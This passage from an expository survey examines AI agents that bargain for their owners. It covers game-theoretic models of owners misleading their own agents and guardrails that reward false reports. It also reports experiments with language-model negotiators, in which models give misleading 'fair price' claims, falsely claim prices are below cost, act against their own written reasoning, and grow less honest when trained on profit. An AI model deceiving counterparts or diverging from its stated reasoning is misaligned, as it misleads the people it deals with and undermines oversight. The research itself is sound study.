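This inference is much weaker for AI agents, because AI agents cost little and people have other reasons to use them. In the experiment reported in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 participants bargained in groups of three, and proposals written by a language model created more joint surplus than proposals people wrote themselves. A seller who meets an AI agent may just be dealing with someone who wanted better proposals.

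An owner can also announce one contract and secretly replace it with another, and can do the same with an AI agent's private prompt. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, found that a public announcement can still commit an agent in some games where secret replacement is possible. Whether it does depends on how the other side's actions affect the owner and on whether the agents' actions are strategic complements. The same two features determine which way a visible bias should point.

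### Misleading an agent that learns

Hidden instructions can still influence the other side if the agents meet many times and learn from each other's behaviour. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, studied software agents that repeatedly play the same game for their users, such as those advertisers use to bid for space on web pages. Each user tells their agent what they want, and the agent learns how to get it.

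The agents in this model minimise *regret*, which is the difference between what an agent earned and what it could have earned by always taking the best single action, given everything the others did. If the agent played *a<sub>t</sub>* in round *t*, the others played *b<sub>t</sub>*, and *u* is the agent's payoff, its regret after *T* rounds is

max<sub>*a*</sub> Σ *u*(*a*, *b<sub>t</sub>*) − Σ *u*(*a<sub>t</sub>*, *b<sub>t</sub>*)

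An agent that earned $300 when some fixed action would have earned $320 has a regret of $20. A *regret-minimising* agent is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero. One common method is to choose each action more often the more it would have earned so far.

The users' reports determine how their agents play, and therefore what the users really earn in the long run. Kolumbus and Nisan treat this as a game between the users, in which each user's move is the report they give to their own agent. They show that reporting the truth is often not the best move, even though it makes the agent optimise for what its user wants.

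One of their examples, given here with larger numbers, is a market with two firms. The price in dollars is 120 minus the firms' total output, and each unit actually costs $60 to make. Each firm tells its agent a cost, and the agents then choose quantities over many rounds. In games of this kind, the average play of regret-minimising agents approaches the Nash equilibrium for the reported costs.

| Reported costs | Outputs | Price | True profits |
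|---|---|---|---|
| $60 and $60 | 20 and 20 | $80 | $400 and $400 |
| $45 and $60 | 30 and 15 | $75 | $450 and $225 |
| $48 and $48 | 24 and 24 | $72 | $288 and $288 |

This market differs only in scale from the one in which He and Libgober's mistaken firm profited by producing too much. A reported cost of $45 has the same effect as that firm's mistake. The rival's agent learns to cut its output from 20 to 15, and the first firm earns $450 instead of $400.

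The rival's agent responds to the large quantities that the false report produces, without ever seeing the report. The false cost keeps one's own agent at 30 units even after the rival has cut back to 15. An honest agent would then earn more by producing 22.5, so it would reduce its output and the rival would expand again.

The second firm has the same incentive to mislead its agent. When each firm's report is the best response to the other's, each reports $48 and earns $288, which is less than if both had been honest. Understating the cost by $12 has the same effect as overestimating the return on each unit by $12. Heifetz and colleagues' formula for overconfidence also gives a bias of 12 for this game, but it assumes that each side always sees the other's disposition, and here neither side does. Long experience of an agent's behaviour can therefore replace a view of its preferences, as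 long as the same agents keep meeting and the rival's agent keeps adapting.

The channel depends on how the rival's agent learns. Regret-minimising agents never punish or reward each other, so the rival's agent gives way without considering what behaviour this encourages. An agent that looked further ahead might keep producing 20 units until the first firm gave up.

Misreporting does not always leave users worse off. In a variant of matching pennies, where one side wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, either user gains by misreporting alone, but if both choose their reports strategically, each does as well in equilibrium as if both had told the truth. In some other games both users gain. Kolumbus and Nisan also prove that a user whose best action is the same whatever the other does can still gain from a false report if they would do better by committing to a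 different action first.

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, found the same problem in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Economists value this rule because people who bid directly can do no better than bid their true value. Suppose an item is worth $40 to one user and $50 to another. If both tell their agents the truth, the first user's agent loses. If the first user instead reports $100, their agent always wins in the long run, paying about $27 on average in the simulations.

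The price is this low because the losing agent has no reason to learn to bid close to $50. It loses the auction whatever it bids, so low bids earn it as much as high ones. In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, the winner has to keep raising its bid until the losing agent is bidding close to its value. Both users then do best by reporting honestly, at least for a large class of learning methods.

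### Constraints that reward a false report

Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, gives a general measure of the incentive to mislead one's own agent. Hold the other agents fixed, and let *U*(*t*) be what an owner really expects to earn after reporting *t*. If the truth is *θ*, the agent's *within-range regret* is

*W* = max<sub>*t*</sub> *U*(*t*) − *U*(*θ*)

*W* is how much more the owner could gain from the best possible report than from an honest one, so honesty is best exactly when *W* is zero. In the market with two firms, *W* is $50 for a firm whose rival is honest, if we count long-run profits as the outcome.

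An agent can have low within-range regret (*W*) and still be a bad agent. If it does the same thing whatever its owner tells it, its *W* is zero, because no report can improve on an honest one. Ordinary regret would reveal the problem, since it also counts actions that the owner cannot bring about.

Dube uses the measure to study guardrails, which are constraints on what an agent does, such as a cap on its bids. A guardrail can have three properties:

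- It is *binding* if an honest report no longer leads to the best action that the owner could get from the agent without the guardrail.
- It is *truthful* if an honest report is still the owner's best report.
- It is *capability-preserving* if some report still leads to that best action.

Dube's trilemma is that no guardrail has all three properties if there is a single best action. If an honest report does not lead to the best action but another report does, the owner gains by giving the other report.

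Dube tested this with 25 language models from five providers. Each model bid for a client in a first-price auction against one competitor, whose bid was equally likely to be anything from $0 to $300. If the item is worth $200 to the client, the best bid is $100, with an expected gain of $33.33. A cap that the model didn't know about then reduced the part of each bid above $40 by 60%. A bid of $100 became $64, which lowered the expected gain to $29.01. A client who claimed a value of $380 would get a bid of $190, which the cap would reduce to the best bid of $100.

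With every model, the client could gain by exaggerating. Seventeen of the models always bid half the reported value, up to the maximum of $300, and for these models the best report averaged 1.76 times the true value. Dube set the cap, so the result does not measure how much clients could gain by getting round a model's actual safety training.

A hard cap of $40 removed the incentive to exaggerate, because no report could produce a higher bid, but it also reduced the expected gain in the $200 case to $21.33. Limiting the allowed bids worked for more models than explaining the cap's formula. When five of the models chose from a list of allowed bids that included the best one, four chose it after an honest report, so exaggeration would not have helped. Explaining the formula to the same five models worked for only two, and the other three overcorrected.

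In this auction the hard cap only hurts the client, because the competitor's bid does not depend on it. In bargaining, however, losing an option can be an advantage, as it was for Schelling's buyer. The trilemma then gives owners a reason to prefer a hard limit, because a limit they can get around by rewording the instructions does not work as a commitment.

But removing an option can also destroy cooperation. In another of Dube's examples, two agents earn 4 each if both take a risky action. An agent that takes the risk alone earns nothing, and an agent that plays safe earns 3 whatever the other does. A guardrail that turns the risky action into the safe one leaves both with 3.

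### An AI that can only cooperate

Ao and Wu study a constraint that removes the option to defect. Users in their model meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma once. In the numerical example, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one user defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0.

Some users are selfish and care only about these material payoffs. The rest are *conditional cooperators*, who value mutual cooperation at an additional 3, or 6 in total. They prefer to cooperate with a cooperator, since 6 is better than the 5 they would get by defecting, but they prefer to defect against a defector. Nobody can see the other user's type.

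Without AI, a conditional cooperator has to guess. Let *T* be the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, *R* the payoff from mutual cooperation, *P* the payoff from mutual defection, *S* the payoff from cooperating with a defector, and *b* the extra value of mutual cooperation. Cooperating is worthwhile if the other side cooperates with a probability of at least

*κ* = (*P* − *S*) / (*R* + *b* − *T* + *P* − *S*)

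In the example, conditional cooperators cooperate only if the other side is at least 50% likely to do so. Selfish users never cooperate, so cooperation is possible only if at least half the population are conditional cooperators. Below that share, everyone defects and earns 1.

Each user chooses between two AI agents. A *moral AI* can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI can cooperate or defect. Each user sees which AI the other has chosen before anyone acts. A conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI can safely cooperate with a moral AI, because the moral AI cannot defect. A selfish user keeps the unconstrained AI and defects against everyone.

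Suppose a fraction *x* of users are conditional cooperators and none of them has adopted the moral AI yet. The first to adopt it gains 5 when meeting another conditional cooperator, because they now cooperate (worth 6) instead of both defecting (worth 1). When meeting a selfish user, the adopter loses 1. Adoption is therefore worthwhile if 5*x* is greater than 1 − *x*, or in general if *x* is above

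(*P* − *S*) / (*R* + *b* − *S*)

This cutoff is 1/6 in the example. If the share of conditional cooperators is between 1/6 and 1/2, the moral AI makes cooperation possible where there would otherwise be none.

Not all conditional cooperators adopt the moral AI. Those who keep the unconstrained AI can still cooperate with adopters, and selfish users cannot exploit them. As adoption spreads, fewer unconstrained conditional cooperators remain who could be induced to cooperate by facing a moral AI, so the benefit of adopting one shrinks until both choices are equally attractive.

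### Why adoption ends

The table applies Ao and Wu's formulas to the example. The payoffs are material, so they exclude the extra value that conditional cooperators place on mutual cooperation.

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using moral AI | Their average payoff | Selfish users' payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 | 1.80 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 | 1.48 |
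| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 40%, everyone earns more on average than the 1 they would get without AI, but selfish users gain most because they earn 5 from each adopter they meet. So under payoff-monotonic selection, their share of the population grows and the share of conditional cooperators falls.

As conditional cooperators become rarer, a moral AI is more likely to meet a selfish user and less likely to get anyone to cooperate, so fewer people want one. When conditional cooperators make up 20% of the population, an adopter earns a material payoff of only 0.60, less than if everyone defected. Adopters accept this because they value the mutual cooperation they sometimes get. The share of conditional cooperators keeps falling towards 1/6, where nobody uses the moral AI, everyone defects, and conditional cooperators earn the same as selfish people.

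Without the AI, a population that started with 40% conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40%. The conditional cooperators would have defected like everyone else, so selfish people would have had no advantage over them. Ao and Wu call the technology self-liquidating because it reduces the number of people who want it. If the share of conditional cooperators starts above 1/2, selfish users also do better in every equilibrium, and the share again falls to 1/6.

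In Frank's account, honest people lose ground because cheats can imitate the outward signs of a conscience. A selfish user cannot fake a moral AI here, because displaying one means giving up the option to defect. The moral AI fails instead because its commitment is unconditional, so it benefits defectors as much as cooperators.

The result describes a long-run tendency, and the model gives no time scale. Ao and Wu assume that people's preferences change slowly compared with their choice of AI. Developers might replace both kinds of AI long before preferences shift much. The AI agents do not evolve in this model, so it does not address whether selection favours some AI constitutions over others.

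### Hidden constraints, faulty constraints and the right to refuse

Ao and Wu change three assumptions in turn. First, each side may see the other's AI only with probability *q*. A moral AI that goes unseen still exposes its user to exploitation but does not win any cooperation. If *q* is high enough (above 1/3 in the example), the adoption cutoff becomes

(*P* − *S*) / (*q*(*R* + *b* − *S*))

At *q* = 0.5, this is 1/3 instead of 1/6. People stop using the moral AI sooner, so more conditional cooperators remain. Better observability makes the commitment more useful, but it also lets selection against its users continue longer. Ao and Wu do not work out every equilibrium for lower *q*, though selfish users never do worse than conditional cooperators.

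Second, the constraint may fail with a small probability *ε*, which leaves the user free to defect. The other side sees that the AI is a moral one but not whether the constraint has failed. This makes the moral AI more attractive. Conditional cooperators still respond to it by cooperating, while its user can sometimes avoid being exploited. The cutoff falls to

(1 − *ε*)(*P* − *S*) / ((1 − *ε*)(*R* + *b* − *S*) + *ε*(*T* − *P*))

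With a 10% failure rate, it is about 15.5% instead of 16.7%. A slightly unreliable constraint therefore stays in use longer and leaves even fewer conditional cooperators at the end. If failures were common, the label would no longer give anyone a reason to cooperate.

Third, users may refuse to interact after seeing the other's AI. Suppose refusal gives both sides a higher payoff than being exploited but a lower one than mutual cooperation. There is then an equilibrium in which everyone adopts the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who has not, which gives even selfish users a reason to adopt it. Everyone gets a payoff of 3, so selection no longer favours either type.

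Other equilibria still favour selfish users. Suppose a refusal leaves each side with 0.5, and 10% of users are conditional cooperators. The conditional cooperators might all adopt the moral AI and refuse to deal with the selfish users, who defect against one another. The conditional cooperators then turn away nine partners out of ten and earn 0.75 on average, while the selfish users earn 0.95. This can happen even though 10% is below the original cutoff of 1/6. The right to refuse can protect cooperation, but whether it does depends on which equilibrium the population reaches.

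An AI that chooses its action according to the other side's AI could offer similar protection without refusing anyone. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues) describes a divorce in which each spouse can hire a flexible or a tough lawyer, and the lawyers know each other's types. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one works like the matching program and cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Even a spouse who cares only about money can do no better than to hire a flexible lawyer, whatever the other spouse does.

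If Ao and Wu's users could choose an AI like the flexible lawyer, selfish users would have the same reason to adopt it. Both types of user would then earn 3, and selection would not favour selfishness. This protection would last only while no agent could look flexible and still defect, as with the secret handshake.

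## What language models do when they bargain

Choosing a tough agent makes sense only if the agent holds out and the other side's agent adjusts to it. Experimenters can check both with language models, because they set what an item is worth to each side and what each agent sees, and can then calculate who gained. Most experiments so far have disclosed valuations, which show how much there is to divide, rather than the other agent's disposition. These experiments are still relevant, because showing a tough disposition would gain nothing if models ignored what they could see of the other side.

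### Auctions with every valuation on display

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and older ones such as GPT-5.1. In its auction, three buyers and three sellers each want to trade one item, and all six name a price at the same time. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. Six copies of the same model played each auction, each told to maximise its own expected payoff.

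Under *coarse* disclosure, each agent had its own valuation and the ranking of the buyers and sellers, but not the others' valuations. Under *full* disclosure, it had every valuation. The table shows the share of the largest possible total gain that five of the models achieved across 30 markets.

| Model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
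| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Full disclosure lowered the total for nine of the ten models. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The auction still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, and those pairs could have produced over 99% of the possible gain, but they failed to trade because the buyers bid less than the sellers asked. Suppose an item is worth $80 to a buyer and $30 to a seller. A buyer that doesn't know the seller's value takes a large risk of losing the trade if it bids far below $80. If each sees the other's value, the buyer may bid $45 while the seller asks for $65, so they don't trade and lose the $50 gain.

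Removing private information, the obstacle to trade in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, does not guarantee a deal. In the bicycle sale, for example, every price between $30 and $80 is an equilibrium, so agents who know both valuations still don't know which price to expect.

Under full disclosure, sellers asked for prices further above their own valuations with every model, and buyers bid further below theirs with every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash. The losses were largest in markets where every worthwhile trade offered a large gain. Nine of the ten models completed fewer trades in those markets, while several completed more in markets where at least one worthwhile trade offered only a small gain. This resembles Heifetz, Segev and Talley's result that a larger surplus makes both sides tougher, though their bargainers saw each other's toughness but not each other's valuations.

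In a smaller test with four of the models, Erdogan and colleagues gave the exact figures to only one side. The better-informed side benefited. The sellers' share of the gains fell when only the buyers had the figures and rose when only the sellers had them. So the models do adjust their demands to the information they are given.

### One seller and one buyer

In the same study, a single seller and a single buyer took turns sending messages, and the last message could only be an acceptance or a refusal. Under coarse disclosure, each agent knew only its own valuation and that a profitable price existed. Under full disclosure, each knew both valuations. Erdogan and colleagues used 15 pairs of valuations and ran each pair twice, once with the seller starting and once with the buyer.

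With a limit of two messages, bargaining becomes the ultimatum game. When GPT-5.1 agents reached a deal, a seller who moved first got on average 69% of the surplus under coarse disclosure and 97% under full disclosure. A buyer who moved first got 73% under coarse disclosure and almost 100% under full disclosure. A proposer that knows the other side's limit can offer barely more than the other side would get without a deal, while one that doesn't know the limit has to leave a margin for error.

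With six messages, the side that starts also makes the last offer. In theory, it could refuse every offer until then and take almost the whole surplus. Grok 4.7 came close to this under full disclosure. The side that started got 99% of the surplus when it was the seller and 83% when it was the buyer.

Several other models divided the surplus more equally when they had more messages. Erdogan and colleagues score a deal as 4*s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the seller's share, so an equal split scores 1 and a deal that gives one side everything scores 0. Under full disclosure, Claude Opus 5.5's deals averaged 0.24 with two messages and 0.92 with six. A score of 0.24 corresponds to a split of about 94–6, and a score of 0.92 to about 64–36.

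Full disclosure could make deals more likely but less equal. With it, 93% of GPT-5.1's four-message negotiations ended in a deal, up from 70%, but the average score of those deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24. In six-message negotiations, with failed talks scored as zero, full disclosure raised the average score for seven models and lowered it for GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7.

Knowing the other side's limit was most useful to an agent that could still make an offer. When sellers started a two-message negotiation, giving only the seller the exact figures, including how much the buyer could afford, increased the seller's average gain with all ten models. When buyers started, the seller could only accept or refuse, and having the figures did not increase its average gain with nine of the ten models.

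GPT-5.1 tended to demand more just before the deadline, when the other side could only accept the offer or get nothing. Under full disclosure, 17 of its 30 six-message negotiations reached the final offer, and in 13 of those the agent making that offer demanded more than it had before. Under coarse disclosure, only five did, and the demand rose in two of them.

Most of these results come from copies of one model bargaining with each other, but Erdogan and colleagues also paired four different models. In auctions, full disclosure reduced the total gain for all six pairings, by 5 to 15 percentage points. In one-to-one bargaining, every pairing scored better under full disclosure when the surplus was small. Few prices then suit both sides, and agents that don't know the figures may never find one. When the surplus was large, the three pairings that included GPT-5.1 scored worse under full disclosure.

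All the models ran at low reasoning effort. The confidence intervals reflect variation between markets, but not variation between a model's repeated runs on the same market.

### Finding a better trade or taking a larger share

In the third setting, two agents exchanged goods, and each began with plenty of the good the other valued more. Under coarse disclosure, each agent learned which good the other preferred, and under full disclosure it also learned by how much.

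In one market, two Claude Sonnet 5 agents with coarse information each gave the other two units, which produced the largest possible total gain. With full information, one of them gave one unit and received two. It gained more, but the total gain was 75% of the maximum because it kept a unit that was worth more to the other agent.

Across 90 such markets, GPT-6 Sol's total fell from 97.7% of the maximum under coarse disclosure to 90.8% under full disclosure. In markets where the second agent had more opportunity to profit from lopsided trades, that agent's gain rose by 11 percentage points of the maximum total, while the first agent's gain fell by 22.5. Despite the example above, Sonnet 5's total rose from 72.1% to 85.6% under full disclosure, and both agents did better, because the exact values helped them find better trades.

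Exact values became more useful as trades became more complicated. With ten kinds of goods instead of two, full disclosure raised the total gain for nine of the ten models and left GPT-6 Sol's nearly unchanged.

Who receives the information also matters. In one test, a third copy of the model acted as a mediator. It was told to maximise the total gain and proposed a trade that both sides could accept or refuse. With exact values, the mediator achieved nearly the maximum gain. When the two sides negotiated directly in the same markets, all four models tested did better with coarse information. The sealed box that DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest for inspections has a similar purpose.

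### Holding out and bluffing

Models that have time to revise their offers may hold out for a while but seldom let a deal fail. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Newer models have since replaced some of these, including GPT-5.2. In each negotiation, a buyer with private information about demand for a product negotiated a quantity and a payment with a seller.

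The agents agreed 98.9% of the time but took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium that Liang and Xu use as a benchmark. Because delay reduced the surplus in the experiment, the extra rounds wasted between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus.

The weakest models were sometimes too willing to agree, accepting contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. Mid-range models did so in 0.6% of negotiations, and the strongest in none.

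*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studied what agents tell each other when they bargain. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B. Newer generations have since replaced all five. Two copies of the same model bargained over everyday goods such as rice or soap. In each of up to six rounds, both named a price and sent a message at the same time. They traded at the midpoint of their two prices as soon as the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's.

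In some negotiations, one side knew both sides' limits, while the other knew only its own limit and the range containing its opponent's. GPT-5.2 rated the informed side's honesty from the transcripts, on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest). A score of 1 meant misleading but technically true claims, and 2 meant withholding information without lying. All five models scored between 1.0 and 1.3. For example, a Sonnet 4.6 seller that could have accepted $1.29 offered $1.95 as a "fair price".

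The uninformed side was mildly credulous, scoring between 2.2 and 2.7 on a scale where 2 meant evaluating claims critically and 3 meant tending to trust them. In models of costly signals, a counterpart ignores claims that are free to make, but these agents did not ignore them entirely. The exact scores depend on the judge. A second judge model, GLM 5.2, ranked the experiments in almost the same order but distinguished lying from misleading differently.

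These ratings don't show whether dishonesty is profitable. Opus 4.7 was the least honest model and earned about as much as the others, but each model bargained only with copies of itself. A model's average share over both roles therefore had to be about half, however honest it was.

A bluff can also harm the agent that makes it. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, a Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of $22.40 and a GPT-5.1 buyer had a maximum of $26.60, and neither was shown the other's figure. The buyer offered $25. The seller wrote in its private notes that this would earn it $2.60, but told the buyer that $25 was below its cost. The buyer concluded in its own notes that the seller's cost was probably somewhat above $25, and raised its offer to $26. The seller could now only accept or refuse. It refused, again claiming that the price was below its cost, and gave up a profit of $3.60.

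In Abreu and Gul's model, a flexible bargainer pretends to be stubborn only as long as the other side might still give way. Here, the seller kept pretending after it could no longer benefit. This is a single negotiation, and Erdogan and colleagues caution that it does not establish that the seller intended to deceive or that the false claim persuaded the buyer.

A model's reasoning does not always predict what it will do next. In 180 negotiations without full disclosure, Sonnet 5 tried 13 times to accept a price that would have lost it money. In 11 of those cases, it recommended refusing in its written explanation. Acemoglu and Yildiz warned that a visible belief commits an agent only if the agent acts on it.

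### Why the side that knew less did better

Standard theory predicts that an informed bargainer will capture most of the surplus when facing an uninformed one. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment, the uninformed side got more with all five models. Each figure in the table is the uninformed side's average share across 80 negotiations, with failed talks counted as zero.

| Model | Uninformed buyer's share | Uninformed seller's share |
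|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

The opening offers explain much of this. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's minimum could be anywhere from $1.20 to $2.10, and the buyer's maximum anywhere from $2.10 to $3.00. Suppose the seller's minimum is $1.90. A buyer that does not know this may open at $1.30, an offer that an informed buyer would expect the seller to reject. Both sides then make concessions from a starting point that favours the buyer. Uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of negotiations, compared with 5–7% when both sides knew everything.

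Miceli-Barone and colleagues liken this ignorance to one of Schelling's commitments. The comparison is loose, because a commitment works by preventing concessions, and the uninformed agents conceded more than fully informed ones did. Their ignorance instead gave them a better starting position.

The informed agents also failed to use what they knew. They opened less aggressively than under full information, and their final offers were less favourable to themselves by 13% to 21% of the surplus. Their misleading messages did not make up for this. When the experimenters removed all messages between GPT-5.2 agents, the uninformed buyer lost about half its advantage, so the messages had on balance helped the buyer, not the informed seller. When the seller was the uninformed side, removing messages hardly changed its advantage.

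In Erdogan and colleagues' auctions, by contrast, the informed side took a larger share. Several differences between the two experiments could explain this. The auctions allowed only one offer and used some newer models. Erdogan and colleagues also told their agents to maximise their own payoff, while the rice seller's instructions included a persona that aimed for "a modest profit". An agent told to be modest may concede because of that instruction, regardless of what it knows about the other side.

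### The model or its instructions?

Experimenters can separate a model's own tendencies from the effect of its prompt by giving different models the same prompt, or one model different prompts. In Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining experiments, for example, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 had the same instructions, but the Grok player who had the last offer took almost everything, while the Opus player in that position shared much more equally.

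In two of the four runs of Anthropic's classifieds market, each participant was equally likely to get Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, both since replaced by newer models. Anthropic estimated that, for the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12.

Some participants asked their agents to bargain hard, and others asked them to be friendly. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. Anthropic found no statistically significant effect of aggressive instructions on selling prices after accounting for asking prices, and none on buying prices or the chance of a sale. However, participants chose their own instructions, and 69 people may be too few to reliably detect a modest effect.

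Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel, in which Claude agents exchanged books for employees in six offices. Anthropic re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

The agents in this market also knew their owners' preferences imperfectly. After a five-minute chat, an agent ranked two books in the same order as its owner 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such an agent's goals already differ from its owner's real interests, but the difference is accidental, so there is no reason to expect it to help the owner in bargaining.

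A model that gets better prices may just be more skilled at pursuing its material payoff, rather than having a different disposition. Liang and Xu provide some evidence that models differ in a way skill does not explain. When copies of one model bargained with each other, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. This order stayed the same when the agents could exchange only numbers, and when delay had no cost.

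Qwen's 70% figure could come from strong buyers or weak sellers. Negotiations between the companies' strongest models suggest weak selling, because Qwen kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the others. Liang and Xu describe it as highly capable, so the cause is not obviously a lack of ability. But models from the same company can differ, and the buyer's share ranged from 53% to 91% across the Qwen models. Results also changed with the setting. For GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share rose from 42% to 51% after a switch to numbers alone. The direction of a model's tendency may therefore persist across settings while its size changes.

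A Yale study compares five leading models in 15,000 simulated negotiations. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), the university's announcement did not name the models or the one that did best.

Training can change a model's bargaining style even when the prompt stays the same. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with its own profit as the reward. A trained buyer lowered the average price by 45% of the surplus against an untrained seller that did not know the buyer's limit. Trained sellers raised the price by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. With the second method, the average price was above the buyer's maximum, so the untrained buyers lost money. Honesty fell in both roles, although the reward did not depend on it.

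The trained sellers and buyers gained in different ways. In a test without messages, the trained buyer's price advantage almost disappeared, so it had depended on what the buyer wrote. The trained seller still got higher prices without messages, but the share of talks that ended in a deal fell from 63% to 2.5% in one setting, so its behaviour was closer to tough bargaining.

When the experimenters trained one model to play both roles and had it bargain with itself, the results favoured the seller and fewer deals went through. The total gain fell by up to 14% of the surplus in settings where only one side was informed. In the sealed-bid model of Heifetz, Segev and Talley, fewer deals also go through when both sides are tough.

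Prompts can have large effects too. Liang and Xu cite work by Imas and colleagues (2025), who kept the model fixed and found that results still varied a lot depending on who wrote the prompt. They also cite a competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues (2026), in which 286 people wrote prompts for agents that held 182,812 negotiations. Prompt strategy was a central influence on the results.

A warm prompt may work better than an aggressive one. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that "warmer" agents achieved better outcomes in MIT's international competition. Warmth may not have caused their success, since entrants who asked for it may also have written better prompts in other ways.

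### Patience that the other side can see

Liang and Xu told their agents how much each side would lose by waiting. This number had the strongest effect of any prompt detail in these experiments, including descriptions of style. In Rubinstein's model, the more patient side gets the larger share. Patience accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that Liang and Xu's design could explain. The language models' capability, the buyer's private information and who made the first offer accounted for the rest. These percentages depend on how widely an experimenter varies each factor, so patience might account for less in another market.

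A prompt can make an agent more or less patient than its owner. This patience is a disposition, because it changes what the agent pursues without changing how much the owner actually loses from delay. In Anthropic's market, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain hard may have changed its manner but not its goal.

Suppose each day of delay actually reduces a deal's value to both owners by 10%. If both prompts state this, Rubinstein's model predicts an equal split. If one owner's prompt instead states a 5% loss and the other side believes it, that owner should get about two thirds. But if the agents take three days to agree on those terms, that owner's share is worth only 49% of the original surplus, slightly less than an equal split on the first day. Since language models often take longer to agree than theory predicts, an owner can easily make an agent too patient. Liang and Xu found that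 the best setting depends on the model and on whether it is buying or selling.

Liang and Xu's agents knew each other's patience settings, so of these experiments, theirs comes closest to full observability. Erdogan and colleagues and Miceli-Barone and colleagues disclosed only valuations, and in Anthropic's classified market, each agent's prompt contained only its own instructions. In a real negotiation, neither side could see the other's patience setting.

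As with overconfidence, an experimenter could test the effect of observability by showing the agent's patience setting to only some counterparts. If the agent's refusals alone make the other side yield, as happens over many rounds with Kolumbus and Nisan's learning agents, some of the gain should remain when the setting is hidden.

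## Whether a disposition spreads through a population

A disposition's payoff in a single negotiation does not show how common it will become. That depends on whether newcomers can displace it, whether it can grow while it is rare, and whether it lasts in a finite population despite continual changes.

A disposition can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose agents can make deals only with others that use the same protocol. Whichever protocol everyone uses is safe, because a newcomer with a different one finds no partners. For the same reason, no protocol can spread from a single user. But if agents in a small population keep switching at random, enough will eventually switch at once to replace even a safe protocol. In the long run, the population spends most of its time using the protocol that takes more switches to replace.

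### Dispositions that die out in turn

A disposition is *dominated* if some other disposition earns more whatever the counterpart's disposition is. Suppose we remove every dominated disposition, then any that are dominated among those left, and so on. Heifetz and colleagues proved that every disposition removed in this way eventually dies out under any payoff-monotonic selection, provided that all possible dispositions are present at the start. If only one is left, the whole population converges to it.

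In the investment game with *a* = 100 and *b* = 0.5, eliminating dominated biases quickly narrows the range. Suppose biases run from −50 (very pessimistic) to 50 (very overconfident) and are fully visible. The best bias is 4.46 against the most overconfident counterpart and 6.25 against the most pessimistic one, so every bias outside that range is dominated. Against counterparts within the range, the best bias lies between 5.25 and 5.28, and further rounds converge on 5.26, the stable bias under full observability. Selection removes biases in roughly the same order. A bias of 6.2 can do well while very pessimistic agents are common, but it loses its advantage as they disappear.

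In the posted-price example, one round of the procedure is enough, because the best toughness doesn't depend on how tough the other buyers are. In the $10 example, toughness earns more against flexible agents and flexibility earns more against tough ones, so neither is dominated and the procedure removes nothing. The theorem therefore doesn't determine the outcome, although selection does lead to the mixture with 40% tough agents.

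Convergence is harder to prove than stability. For altruism and spite in the investment game, Heifetz and colleagues could prove convergence only when *b* is between −0.5 and 0.4 and not zero, while earlier authors had shown that the same outcome is stable against newcomers over a wider range. The theorem also requires a single equilibrium for each pair of dispositions, so it doesn't apply to the bicycle sale. It doesn't give the speed of convergence, and it assumes that no new dispositions arrive before the population converges.

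Partial observability complicates the proof because an agent that cannot see its counterpart's disposition responds to the population average, which changes as selection proceeds. Heifetz and colleagues therefore eliminate dispositions in steps. Extreme dispositions die out whatever the average is. Their disappearance confines the average to a narrower range, where more dispositions are dominated, and the process repeats. The range shrinks to a point if the best bias moves by less than one unit when the counterpart's bias and the average both rise by one unit. The investment game meets this condition, so its population converges to the stable bias given earlier for each *q*.

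### When a fixed rule is cheaper than adapting

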